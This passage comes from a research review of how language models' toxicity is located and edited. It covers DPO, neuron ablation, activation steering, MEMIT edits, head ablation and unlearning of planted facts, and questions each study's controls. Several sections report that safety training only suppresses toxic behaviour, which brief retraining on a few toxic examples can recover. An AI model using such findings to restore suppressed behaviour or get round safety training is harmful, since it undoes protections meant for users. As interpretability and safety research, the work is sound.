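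Switching the neurons off altogether did not help much more. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the activations of 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium to zero in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, an early version of the work. Toxicity, measured with Perspective API, fell from 0.453 to 0.409, compared with 0.208 after DPO. Switching off only the 36 neurons with positive average activations lowered toxicity slightly further, to 0.398. This is probably because a toxic value vector with a negative activation slightly reduces toxicity, so setting the activation to zero removes that benefit.

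The group's estimates of the toxic neurons' share have varied widely. The abstract of a 2024 workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, gives 31.8%. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* gives 4.9%, but this is a share of the change in what neurons write along the probe's direction, not of the change in the text's toxicity. Turning the toxic neurons down in that experiment accounts for about 20% of the reduction in the text's toxicity. The percentage depends on the measure and the set of neurons, but every version attributes most of the reduction to other neurons.

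The other half of Lee and colleagues' finding, that DPO barely changes the value vectors, still holds after this correction. In all four models, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals after DPO.

### Four groups of neurons

To find out where the rest of the reduction came from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}}\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

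As before, *m* is a neuron's activation and **v** is its value vector, while **w** is the probe's direction. The dot product measures how far the neuron's output extends along that direction, and dividing by the length of **w** removes the effect of the probe's scale. The activations are averages over 1,199 prompts and the 20 tokens generated after each. A positive Δ means that after DPO the neuron adds less toxicity or counteracts it more strongly.

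Between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons had a positive Δ, depending on the model, and the rest changed in the opposite direction. The fall in toxicity is therefore the net effect of two large sets of opposing changes. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with a positive Δ by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity, and by whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO.

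The table below uses invented activations and contributions to show how each group can lower toxicity by the same amount, 0.025. Each value vector has a component of +0.5 or −0.5 along the toxicity direction. The last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons that reduced toxicity.

| Value vector | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
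|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+0.5) | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.100 → 0.075 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic (+0.5) | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.050 → −0.075 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | 0.10 → 0.15 | −0.050 → −0.075 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | −0.20 → −0.15 | 0.100 → 0.075 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The original explanation applies to only some of the neurons in the top row. GPT-2 medium has few neurons in the positive groups because 87% of its neurons have a negative average activation, compared with about half in the other models.

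When Yang and colleagues set all four groups of neurons in the original models to their post-DPO levels, toxicity fell below the DPO result in GPT-2 medium (0.139) and Mistral (0.138), and came close to it in Gemma (0.260) and Llama (0.278). Doing the same with the neurons that had moved in the opposite direction raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium.

Part of this account is true by definition. Value vectors barely change during DPO, so a neuron with a toxic vector can have a positive Δ only if its activation falls, and one with an anti-toxic vector only if its activation rises. The fact that each group moves in the right direction is therefore not separate evidence. The changes in toxicity are better evidence because a classifier measured them on the models' generated text, and they show that contributions along the probe's direction affect how toxic that text is. The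 four groups sometimes beat DPO, which is unsurprising because they leave out every neuron that DPO moved the wrong way.

The four groups together contain more than half of a model's MLP neurons, so they can hardly be called a location. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random set of the same size, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect depends on selecting these neurons.

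The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues also tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, roughly corresponding to swearwords, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. A neuron that counts as toxic for swearwords may therefore count as anti-toxic for insults.

### Imitating DPO without training

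Yang and colleagues used these results to design an edit that imitates DPO while the model runs, without changing any weights. They again divided the neurons into four groups, but this time without using the DPO-trained model. In each group, they took the 55% of neurons whose value vectors aligned most strongly with the toxicity direction or its opposite. They raised or lowered each selected neuron's activation by 1%, whichever should reduce toxicity.

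| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with the edit | F1 after DPO | F1 with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduced toxicity more than DPO in three models and equalled it in Llama. It also raised perplexity less than DPO did. But F1, a measure of language quality based on how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones, was lower with the edit than with DPO in every model. Editing 80% of the neurons in each group lowered toxicity much further, to 0.045 in Llama, but also lowered F1 further.

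The edit requires knowing the toxicity direction, the value vectors, and whether each neuron's activation is normally positive or negative. It doesn't require preference pairs or even a trained probe. Yang and colleagues also built a direction by subtracting the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace", from that of five swearwords. With this direction, editing 55% of neurons reduced toxicity less than DPO in all four models, but editing 60% did better than DPO in Gemma and Mistral.

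Toxicity fell substantially in all four models even when Yang and colleagues picked the neurons with the smallest activations instead of the most toxic ones. This choice worked better in GPT-2 medium (0.111) and worse in the other three. Both versions moved each neuron's activation in the direction that should lower toxicity, so knowing that direction may matter more than knowing which neurons are most toxic.

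An even simpler edit used no information about individual neurons. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's residual stream achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, although in Llama it lowered F1 more than DPO did. Someone who knows the direction for toxicity in the residual stream can therefore reduce toxicity considerably without knowing which neurons produce it.

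### English training and other languages

If DPO works by shifting the residual stream, training in one language should also help in other languages where the model represents toxicity similarly. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* by training six models on the same English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used, then giving the models toxic prompts in 17 languages.

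After safety training, the chance that mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged across languages. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because they trained less than 2% of those models' weights to save computation. The models' text also became somewhat less fluent and, in most cases, less varied.

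The result was unexpected because earlier studies had found that training a model to refuse malicious requests in English carries over poorly to other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later linked refusals in other languages to a small set of attention weights shared with English, and found that randomly chosen weights mattered much less.

To explain the transfer in mGPT, Li and colleagues used an English probe to find the 100 most toxic value vectors. They kept the 36 whose neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, had positive average activations on toxic English prompts. Some of these vectors promote related words in several languages, including one that promotes words for women and sex in English, Spanish, German and Russian. These 36 neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and their activations fell in all 17 languages after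 the English-only training.

The transfer may occur because a shared neuron activates when the residual stream matches its key, whichever language the prompt is in. An offset learned from English examples should therefore also work in Spanish if the model represents the two languages similarly.

Li and colleagues tested that condition by measuring how reliably mGPT's internal representation of a sentence could identify its English translation among 200 candidates. Languages whose translations were identified more reliably also had larger reductions in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's original training data, so the model may handle them less well in general. Either way, developers can use the test to predict easily which languages will benefit least from English training.

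Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to the suppression of these 36 neurons. As evidence, they report that subtracting a fixed amount from the neurons' activations reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This does not necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because subtracting a fixed amount can push an activation well below zero, so that the neuron actively reduces toxicity instead of merely ceasing to promote it. The experiment shows that the 36 neurons can control toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly through them. To measure how much of DPO's effect comes from these neurons, Li and colleagues would have had to set the activations to their post-DPO levels, as Yang and colleagues did.

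### Telling suppression from erasure

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with REPO, a method that trains on the same kind of pairs but is designed to erase toxicity instead of suppressing it. REPO adds a small classifier that uses the model's internal representation of each token to classify the text as toxic or polite. Training pushes the model to make its representations of toxic and polite text indistinguishable, while keeping its predictions on polite text close to the original model's. Like DPO, REPO doesn't require a list of toxic neurons.

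DPO and REPO reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* by similar amounts, from 0.513 to 0.224 and 0.206 respectively. Inside the models the researchers examined, however, DPO made small changes across many layers and tokens, whereas REPO made larger changes, mostly to toxic tokens in later layers. REPO also changed the activations of the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did. A training method can therefore strongly affect the neurons behind a behaviour without anyone locating them first.

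With both methods, the neurons that changed most were those pointing most strongly towards or away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues had found almost no correlation between how toxic a neuron is and how its activation changed, and described DPO's changes as largely random. The two results are compatible because the correlation can be close to zero even when the neurons at both extremes change most, if some of their activations rise and others fall.

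Neither method erased the toxic behaviour completely, but DPO left more of it recoverable. After brief retraining on ten toxic examples, toxicity rose to 0.357 in the DPO model and 0.294 in the REPO model. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's lower score to its precise changes in later layers. However, REPO also changes the weights more overall, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the changes' size from that of their location.

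A developer can use relearning tests to discover that a behaviour is recoverable without locating it in the model. But they can't tell from the DPO model's recovery alone what the training left behind. Lee and colleagues could determine this for GPT-2 because they had located the toxic value vectors before training and could check them afterwards. They found that DPO, which didn't use the vectors' location, had only suppressed the toxicity.

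## Whether edits aimed at located toxicity beat edits elsewhere

DPO reduces toxicity without anyone specifying which neurons are toxic, and it leaves those neurons in place. Several research groups have instead located the components responsible for toxic text and edited only those. These edits usually reduce toxicity, but only some of the experiments repeat the edit at random locations, and the results of those that do conflict.

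### Toxic memories in GPT-2 XL

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (2025), Das, Kumar and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the fact-editing experiments. They applied causal tracing and MEMIT to toxicity in GPT-2 XL, using 1,298 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that scored below 0.5 for toxicity but whose 25 continuations averaged above 0.5.

The prompts had no factual subject to add noise to, so Das and colleagues split each prompt into phrases, scored each phrase with Perspective API, and added noise to the most toxic one. They then measured which states, when restored, brought back the first token of the toxic continuation. For most prompts, the largest effects came from the first six of the model's 48 layers, and they concluded that the early MLP layers hold "toxic memories".

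Next they used MEMIT to edit the model so that it would continue each prompt with either the first word of a polite continuation or a canned refusal. They edited the traced layers, layers drawn at random from the whole model, or layers drawn at random from the first 15. The table gives the results for the refusal, which worked better.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
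|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| One random layer | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| One random early layer | 54.1% | 91.9 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random early layers | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity from 62.86% to 28.61% and raised perplexity from 78.18 to 106.06. Editing several traced layers raised perplexity by almost the same amount but left 53% of continuations toxic. The paper's abstract highlights the random-layer result just after describing the toxic memories in early layers, so a reader could easily credit it to the tracing.

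The random edits did more damage than the perplexity figures suggest. Perplexity here measures how well the edited model predicts the prompts, so what the model writes can get worse without perplexity rising. Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of ten continuations for each of about 100 prompts. The model scored 2.73 after edits to random layers, 3.19 after edits to random early layers and 3.29 after edits to the traced layers. A sample continuation from the model with random layers edited is non-toxic but useless, because it keeps repeating the words "provocative prompts", apparently left over from the canned refusal.

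Tracing was more helpful for what Das and colleagues call deletion. This version of MEMIT needs no replacement text. It searches for a change δ to the model's hidden state that makes the toxic token less likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(o_j \mid x_j;\delta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x;\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here *o*ⱼ is the first token of the toxic continuation of prompt *x*ⱼ. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises changes to the model's predictions on a standard set of prompts *x*. MEMIT then alters the MLP weights so that they produce the shifted state. Like Hase and colleagues' fact erasure task, this edit only lowers a token's probability, so it shows that the behaviour was suppressed rather than erased.

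On the sample of about 100 prompts, deletion at the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102 and a coherence score of 3.82. Deletion at random early layers left 19.4% toxic, but perplexity was worse at 126 and coherence was worse at 3.69. The difference in toxicity could be chance, so the traced layers offer the better balance between toxicity and text quality. The random layers were drawn from the first 15, a range that includes the traced ones, so the comparison doesn't test deletion in the middle or at the end of the model.

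Das and colleagues also tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Detoxification* that earlier detoxifying edits rely on localisation tied to specific entities, which is ineffective against adversarial inputs. Edits keyed to one phrase in one prompt may have the same weakness.

### Choosing attention heads by necessity and sufficiency

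Tracing may simply be a poor way to choose what to edit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, looked for attention heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, using a measure from the theory of causation. Let *Z* be 1 when some feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *Y*(*z*) be 1 if the text would be toxic with *Z* set to *z*. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is

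$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(1)=1 \ \text{and}\ Y(0)=0\big)$$

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of cases that are toxic with the feature and would not be toxic without it. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 30 lead to toxic text either way, 50 lead to polite text either way, 15 lead to toxic text only when the feature is present, and 5 only when it is absent. The PNS is then 0.15.

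Calculating it exactly requires seeing both versions of every case, which Wang and colleagues consider infeasible. They use a lower bound on its logarithm instead, estimated from recorded activations. For each head they fit a linear model that predicts whether a sentence is toxic from the head's output **z** and a context vector **c**. The context vector has 32 numbers and comes from a separate network that compresses the activations of the heads. It stands for whatever they share, such as the sentence's topic and style. With β and γ as the fitted coefficients and σ² as the variance of the linear model's errors, the bound is

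$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + 2a_ib_i\right), \qquad a_i = \boldsymbol\beta\cdot(\mathbf{z}_i-\bar{\mathbf{z}}),\quad b_i = \boldsymbol\gamma\cdot(\mathbf{c}_i-\bar{\mathbf{c}})$$

*a*ᵢ is how far the head's output moves the prediction for sentence *i* away from the average, and *b*ᵢ is how far the context moves it. Since *a*² + 2*ab* equals (*a* + *b*)² − *b*², the score measures how much more the predictions vary with the head and context together than with the context alone.

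The score is less causal than its name suggests. Computing it doesn't involve switching any heads off, and the labels describe sentences the model reads, not text it writes. It is close to a linear probe with a correction for context. The sum can also be positive, unlike the logarithm of a probability, so it is better used to rank heads than to estimate the PNS. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim full causal identification.

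They then steered the top-ranked heads with inference-time intervention, the method that Wang and Veitch had examined for truthfulness, using toxic and polite sentences in place of false and true answers. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, steering between 5 and 36 heads per model. This reduced toxicity more than steering heads chosen by probe accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5.3 points on a 100-point scale, though some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. On Llama-3-8B and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, the average toxicity score fell from 0.250 to 0.208 with probe-chosen heads and to 0.183 with PNS-chosen heads. Perplexity rose by less than 1.5 in every combination.

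The random-location control used a variant that builds a separate steering vector for each prompt from the 256 most similar pairs of toxic and polite sentences. All three versions steered 36 heads in Llama-3-8B at the same strength.

| Heads steered | Toxicity | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | – | 13.0 |
| 36 random heads | 0.245 | 2.1% | 14.9 |
| 36 heads chosen by probe accuracy | 0.204 | 18.3% | 14.2 |
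| 36 heads chosen by PNS | 0.173 | 30.9% | 14.8 |

The located heads did far better than the random ones at nearly equal perplexity. This is the clearest success for localisation among the toxicity edits. But Wang and colleagues didn't optimise the edit at each head, so the comparison may be unfair to the random heads in the way that Wang and Veitch described. The result supports choosing heads carefully for this kind of steering, but other heads might work with a better edit.

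A further control by Wang and colleagues is hard to interpret. When they shuffled which polite sentence went with which toxic one, the reduction in toxicity almost vanished (0.248). They conclude that the steering works because the paired sentences match in meaning. However, their formula for the shuffled version takes a plain average of the differences, which stays the same when the polite sentences swap partners. The steering vector should therefore hardly have changed, unless the shuffle also brought in sentences from outside the 256 pairs.

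Switching heads off entirely tests necessity more directly. Removing the top 36 PNS-ranked heads lowered toxicity by 16.4% and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Removing the top 36 probe-ranked heads lowered toxicity by only 4.3% and more than doubled perplexity. This shows that PNS ranks heads better than probe accuracy does, but the test did not include removing random heads, so it is unclear how much of the 16.4% reduction would have come from removing any 36 heads.

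At the settings used for the main results, steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the four models, a loss that perplexity didn't reveal. The human ratings add little because the raters were two of the paper's authors and rated only 60 outputs per method, though they didn't know which method had produced each text. PNS and probe-chosen heads differed by about one output in these ratings. Steering heads barely worked on the larger Vicuna-13B, where the best of four settings lowered toxicity from 0.213 to 0.204.

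### Ablating heads in a 70-billion-parameter model

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tested edits to located attention heads in a much larger model. They gave Llama models 200 toxic Wikipedia comments and decoded each head's output with a lens, a small decoder trained to predict the next token from an activation inside the network. They scored each head by the number of toxic words among its top 50 tokens, then compared setting the 15 highest-scoring heads to zero with zeroing 15 random heads.

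| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Toxic words found in the top five heads | 35% | 10% |
| Change in toxicity, 15 located heads off | −16.7% | −4.1% |
| Change in toxicity, 15 random heads off | +5.2% | −0.5% |
| Prompts in the ablation test | 100 | 40 |

Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that ablating the located heads in the 70B model is no more effective than ablating random ones. They suggest the method works only when a few heads carry enough of the toxic signal, but acknowledge that they base this explanation on observation rather than an experiment.

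The 70B result is weaker evidence against localisation than it appears. With 40 prompts, a difference of 3.6 percentage points could be chance, but the test could just as easily have missed a modest real effect. The 70B model also has five times as many heads as the 8B model, so switching off 15 removes a much smaller share of them, and matching the 8B test would have meant switching off about 75. The toxic signal in the 70B model is also far from evenly spread, because five of its 5,120 heads hold much more than the 0.1% they would hold if it were.

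The 8B success is fragile too. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the ablation with heads chosen by three other lenses. Each lens picked the same strongest head as the main lens and shared at least three of its top five. But ablating their choices changed toxicity by −7.3%, −0.8% and +0.4%. If the located heads were the source of the toxicity, such similar selections should have produced more similar results. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that differences of a few points are noise, but the gap between the main lens's −16.7% and +0.4% is larger than that.

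They also looked beyond attention heads, subtracting a toxicity direction at six kinds of place in the network, at a strength that raised perplexity by no more than 10%. In the 8B model, subtracting it from the outputs of MLP layers lowered toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as subtracting it at the heads. The lens had detected the least toxicity in those outputs and a lot in the inputs to the MLP layers, where the same edit made the model more toxic. Across the six kinds of place, detected toxicity and the effect of editing had a correlation of −0.43. Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support the idea that the best place to edit is where toxicity is easiest to detect.

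### Scaling neurons and output directions

Other methods change neurons or directions instead of heads. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compare activations on toxic and neutral prompts to find the layers and neurons that differ most. Their first method, Meow2X, scales those neurons while the model runs, and their second, TRNE, makes a small rank-one change to the weights, the same form of update as ROME. Neither needs gradient descent. They report that the methods consistently reduced toxicity and preserved language quality across five models, two benchmarks and 90 configurations. They also found that relying on a single toxicity classifier systematically underestimates toxicity, a caution that applies to most of the experiments above.

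Consistent results across 90 configurations are good evidence that the edits work, but not that they work because of their location. The paper's abstract compares the models before and after editing and mentions no edits to random neurons.

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts* that methods based on individual neurons confuse the parts that detect toxicity with the parts that generate it. Their own edit, EigenShift, changes only the final matrix *W*, which converts the last hidden state **h** into logits. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions:

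$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

Each direction in a model's hidden state promotes or discourages a pattern of tokens with a certain strength. EigenShift, a method by Shaik and colleagues, finds the directions along which hidden states are larger, on average, just before a toxic token than before other tokens, and reduces their strengths. In Llama-2, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 11.1% to 4.7% but raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.8. Setting "expert" neurons to zero removed all the toxicity but raised perplexity to over 43,000. In GPT-2 XL, EigenShift reduced toxicity only from 8.8% to 8.0%.

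The neuron baseline is easy to beat. A common definition counts a neuron as an expert if its activation separates toxic from polite text better than chance, and Shaik and colleagues found that 19% of the neurons in Llama-3.1 meet it. Zeroing close to that many neurons would probably ruin a model regardless of where they were. The main experiments also have no control that weakens random directions of *W*. EigenShift acts at the model's last step, so it leaves the computation leading up to the toxic word intact.

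### Why the studies disagree about where toxicity is

These studies place toxicity almost everywhere in the network, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Where it places toxicity | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Early MLP layers | Which restored states bring back a toxic token |
| Beniwal and Singh | Mostly early MLP layers | Which activations differ between toxic and neutral prompts |
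| Lee and colleagues | MLP value vectors, many in later layers | Which vectors align with a probe on the last layer |
| *Executing Toxicity* | Late MLP layers | Which patches transfer the effect of toxic fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | A few dozen attention heads | Which heads help to predict that a sentence is toxic |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues | Late attention heads | Which heads' outputs decode into toxic words |
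| Shaik and colleagues | Middle to late layers for detection, output directions for generation | Which layers classify toxic text best, and which directions precede toxic tokens |

Much of the disagreement over whether early or late layers matter may arise because some methods find where a model reads toxic text and others find where it writes it. Das and colleagues added noise to the most toxic phrase in the prompt, so restoring an early layer probably repairs the model's reading of that phrase before later layers use it. A method that looks for toxic words in a component's output will tend to find late components, because a model settles on its next word in the late layers. Lee and colleagues searched for value vectors that match a last-layer probe, which also favours components that write toxicity in the form the last layer uses. *Executing Toxicity* instead measured what one round of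 fine-tuning changed. These findings can all be true of the same model. Guo and colleagues described a similar division between early and late layers for facts.

What a study finds also depends on which components it searches. Wang and colleagues scored only attention heads, and Lee and colleagues looked for toxic vectors only in MLP layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues used one method to compare several kinds of component and found that the best places to edit were outside the attention heads.

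Some studies use similar words for a different behaviour. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 "safety neurons" in each of three chat models and found almost none in the early layers. They were most common in layers 12 to 16 of the two Llama models and layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't contradict the findings about early MLP layers, because these neurons are meant to trigger refusals of harmful requests, and a model can recognise and refuse a dangerous request without using any of the components that would produce an insult.

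The studies also used different prompts. Das and colleagues chose harmless-looking prompts that lead to toxic text, while Pettyjohn and colleagues used openly toxic comments. Two of Wang and colleagues' three datasets consist largely of prejudice expressed without slurs. A count of toxic words will miss most of that prejudice, and Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring favours explicit language.

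Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models rather than methods. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2, subtracting the toxicity direction worked best at the input to the attention layers, but the same edit had almost no effect in Llama-3-8B. Beniwal and Singh also found that the location varies between architectures, so a developer can't assume that a location found in one model will apply to another.

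Toxicity may not have a single location even within one model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, especially in the early layers, so the direction that separates toxic from polite text changes from layer to layer. Within a layer, the probe they examined used many dimensions of the residual stream, with none dominating. They infer that editing single neurons is unlikely to be enough.

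Atil and colleagues therefore train the model at nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. At each layer *i*, their method penalises the squared dot product between the hidden state of a toxic text and that layer's toxicity direction, which pushes the hidden state's component along that direction towards zero. A separate term keeps the model's handling of ordinary text close to the original. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% when they applied a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. The two methods differ in training objective as well as in the layers they target, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spreading the edit across layers. But if a model represents toxicity differently at each depth, an edit to one layer leaves the other representations for later layers to use.

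## Whether changing the right weights makes removal last

When editing a located component in the toxicity experiments works no better than editing a random one, the localisation method may have picked the wrong component, or the right component may be no better a place to edit. More experiments of the same kind can't settle which, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything. Checking one localisation method against another doesn't help either, as *LACUNA* points out, because the two can agree and both be wrong.

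In two studies, researchers planted invented facts in chosen weights so that their location was known, but the results seem to conflict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that unlearning at the known location was no better than unlearning elsewhere, while *LACUNA* links precise targeting to more lasting removal.

### Unlearning at a planted location

Lee and colleagues first tested existing localisation methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and used a tenth of it as the forget set. They ranked the value vectors by relevance to the forget set, using three methods (Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE). They then trained each model to forget that set by updating the top 10% of vectors, and compared this with updating a random 10%.

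To measure how much a model still remembers, they used extraction strength:

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the right answer in tokens, and *k*_min is the number of opening tokens the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it must be given 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, ES is 0.75. A good method lowers ES on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. Stronger unlearning usually lowers ES on both sets, so the researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and reported the area under the curve.

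The random vectors scored best on both models. On OLMo they scored 0.582, against 0.542 for the best localisation method. On Llama the scores were 0.529 and 0.525, a difference within the variation between random draws. Random vectors also did best on the second measure, forgetting at 95% of the original general performance.

WAGLE was designed to choose individual weights, not value vectors, so Lee and colleagues also tested the original version, which updates the 80% of weights it ranks highest. Updating a random 80% still worked better. But two sets that each cover 80% of a model share most of their weights, so this is a weak test of whether location matters.

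These results could simply mean that the localisation methods are poor. The planting experiment removes that possibility:

1. The researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set. The resulting model never saw the forget set, so it shows what perfect unlearning would produce.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set while changing only those vectors.
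3. They picked another 10% from the remaining vectors.
4. They ran the same unlearning method twice, once on the planted vectors and once on the others.

The experiments used four unlearning methods. WGA trains the model to make the old answers less likely. NPO does this with a version of the DPO loss that uses only unwanted answers, while DPO also rewards answers like "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's hidden states on forget-set questions towards a fixed random direction. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five random draws, where higher is better.

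| Method | Llama, planted vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, planted vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the others did better in seven, with every p-value above 0.3. Five draws could be too few to detect a small advantage, but method mattered far more than location. On Llama, switching from DPO to NPO raised the score by about 0.13, whereas the average gap between locations never exceeded 0.018. A smaller test with 2,025 invented personal records also showed no clear difference (0.482 for the planted vectors, 0.473 for the others, p = 0.44).

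Lee and colleagues then considered whether training on outputs was the cause, since many settings of the weights produce the same output. They replaced the unlearning loss with one that pushes each MLP layer's output towards the same layer's output in the model that never saw the forget set. In Llama, training the wrong vectors reproduced those layer outputs about as well as training the planted ones.

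An MLP layer's output is a sum of value vectors, so one neuron can cancel another's contribution. Suppose a planted vector adds 4 to the logit of a fictitious author's birthplace. Another neuron that responds to the same question can learn to add −4. The layer's output then matches that of a model that never learned the fact, even though the planted vector is unchanged. Matching layer outputs therefore don't rule out suppression. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain the models to see whether the facts came back, so their experiment doesn't show which location gives more lasting removal.

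### Personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* does include a relearning test. The paper planted the details of 1,200 invented people in two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B. It divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, chosen individually at random. During further pretraining on billions of tokens, text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set. Neither model memorised the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

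The researchers then tested three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit changed a preset range of early layers, MemFlex used gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, could change the whole model. They also built an oracle method, OracleGrad, which trains only the weights where the forget set is known to be stored. Its loss, called gradient difference, makes forget-set answers less likely and retain-set answers more likely.

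To measure how precisely each method targeted the planted weights, they scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed the planting. They report an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted weight has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. The table gives results for email addresses, with the 1B model first in each cell. The first two results columns show the share of answer tokens the model still got right.

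| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

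The oracle's high AUC follows from its design, since it can't change any other weights. The other methods' low AUCs are more informative. None exceeded 0.516 for any of the four kinds of personal detail, yet the model trained with SimNPO forgot most of the material. So a model can stop giving the answers even when training has barely distinguished the weights that hold them from the rest. This agrees with Lee and colleagues.

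The oracle also didn't always produce the most forgetting. With the oracle, the 1B model still got 6.3% of phone-number tokens right, compared with 1.7% with SimNPO and 1.5% with MemFlex.

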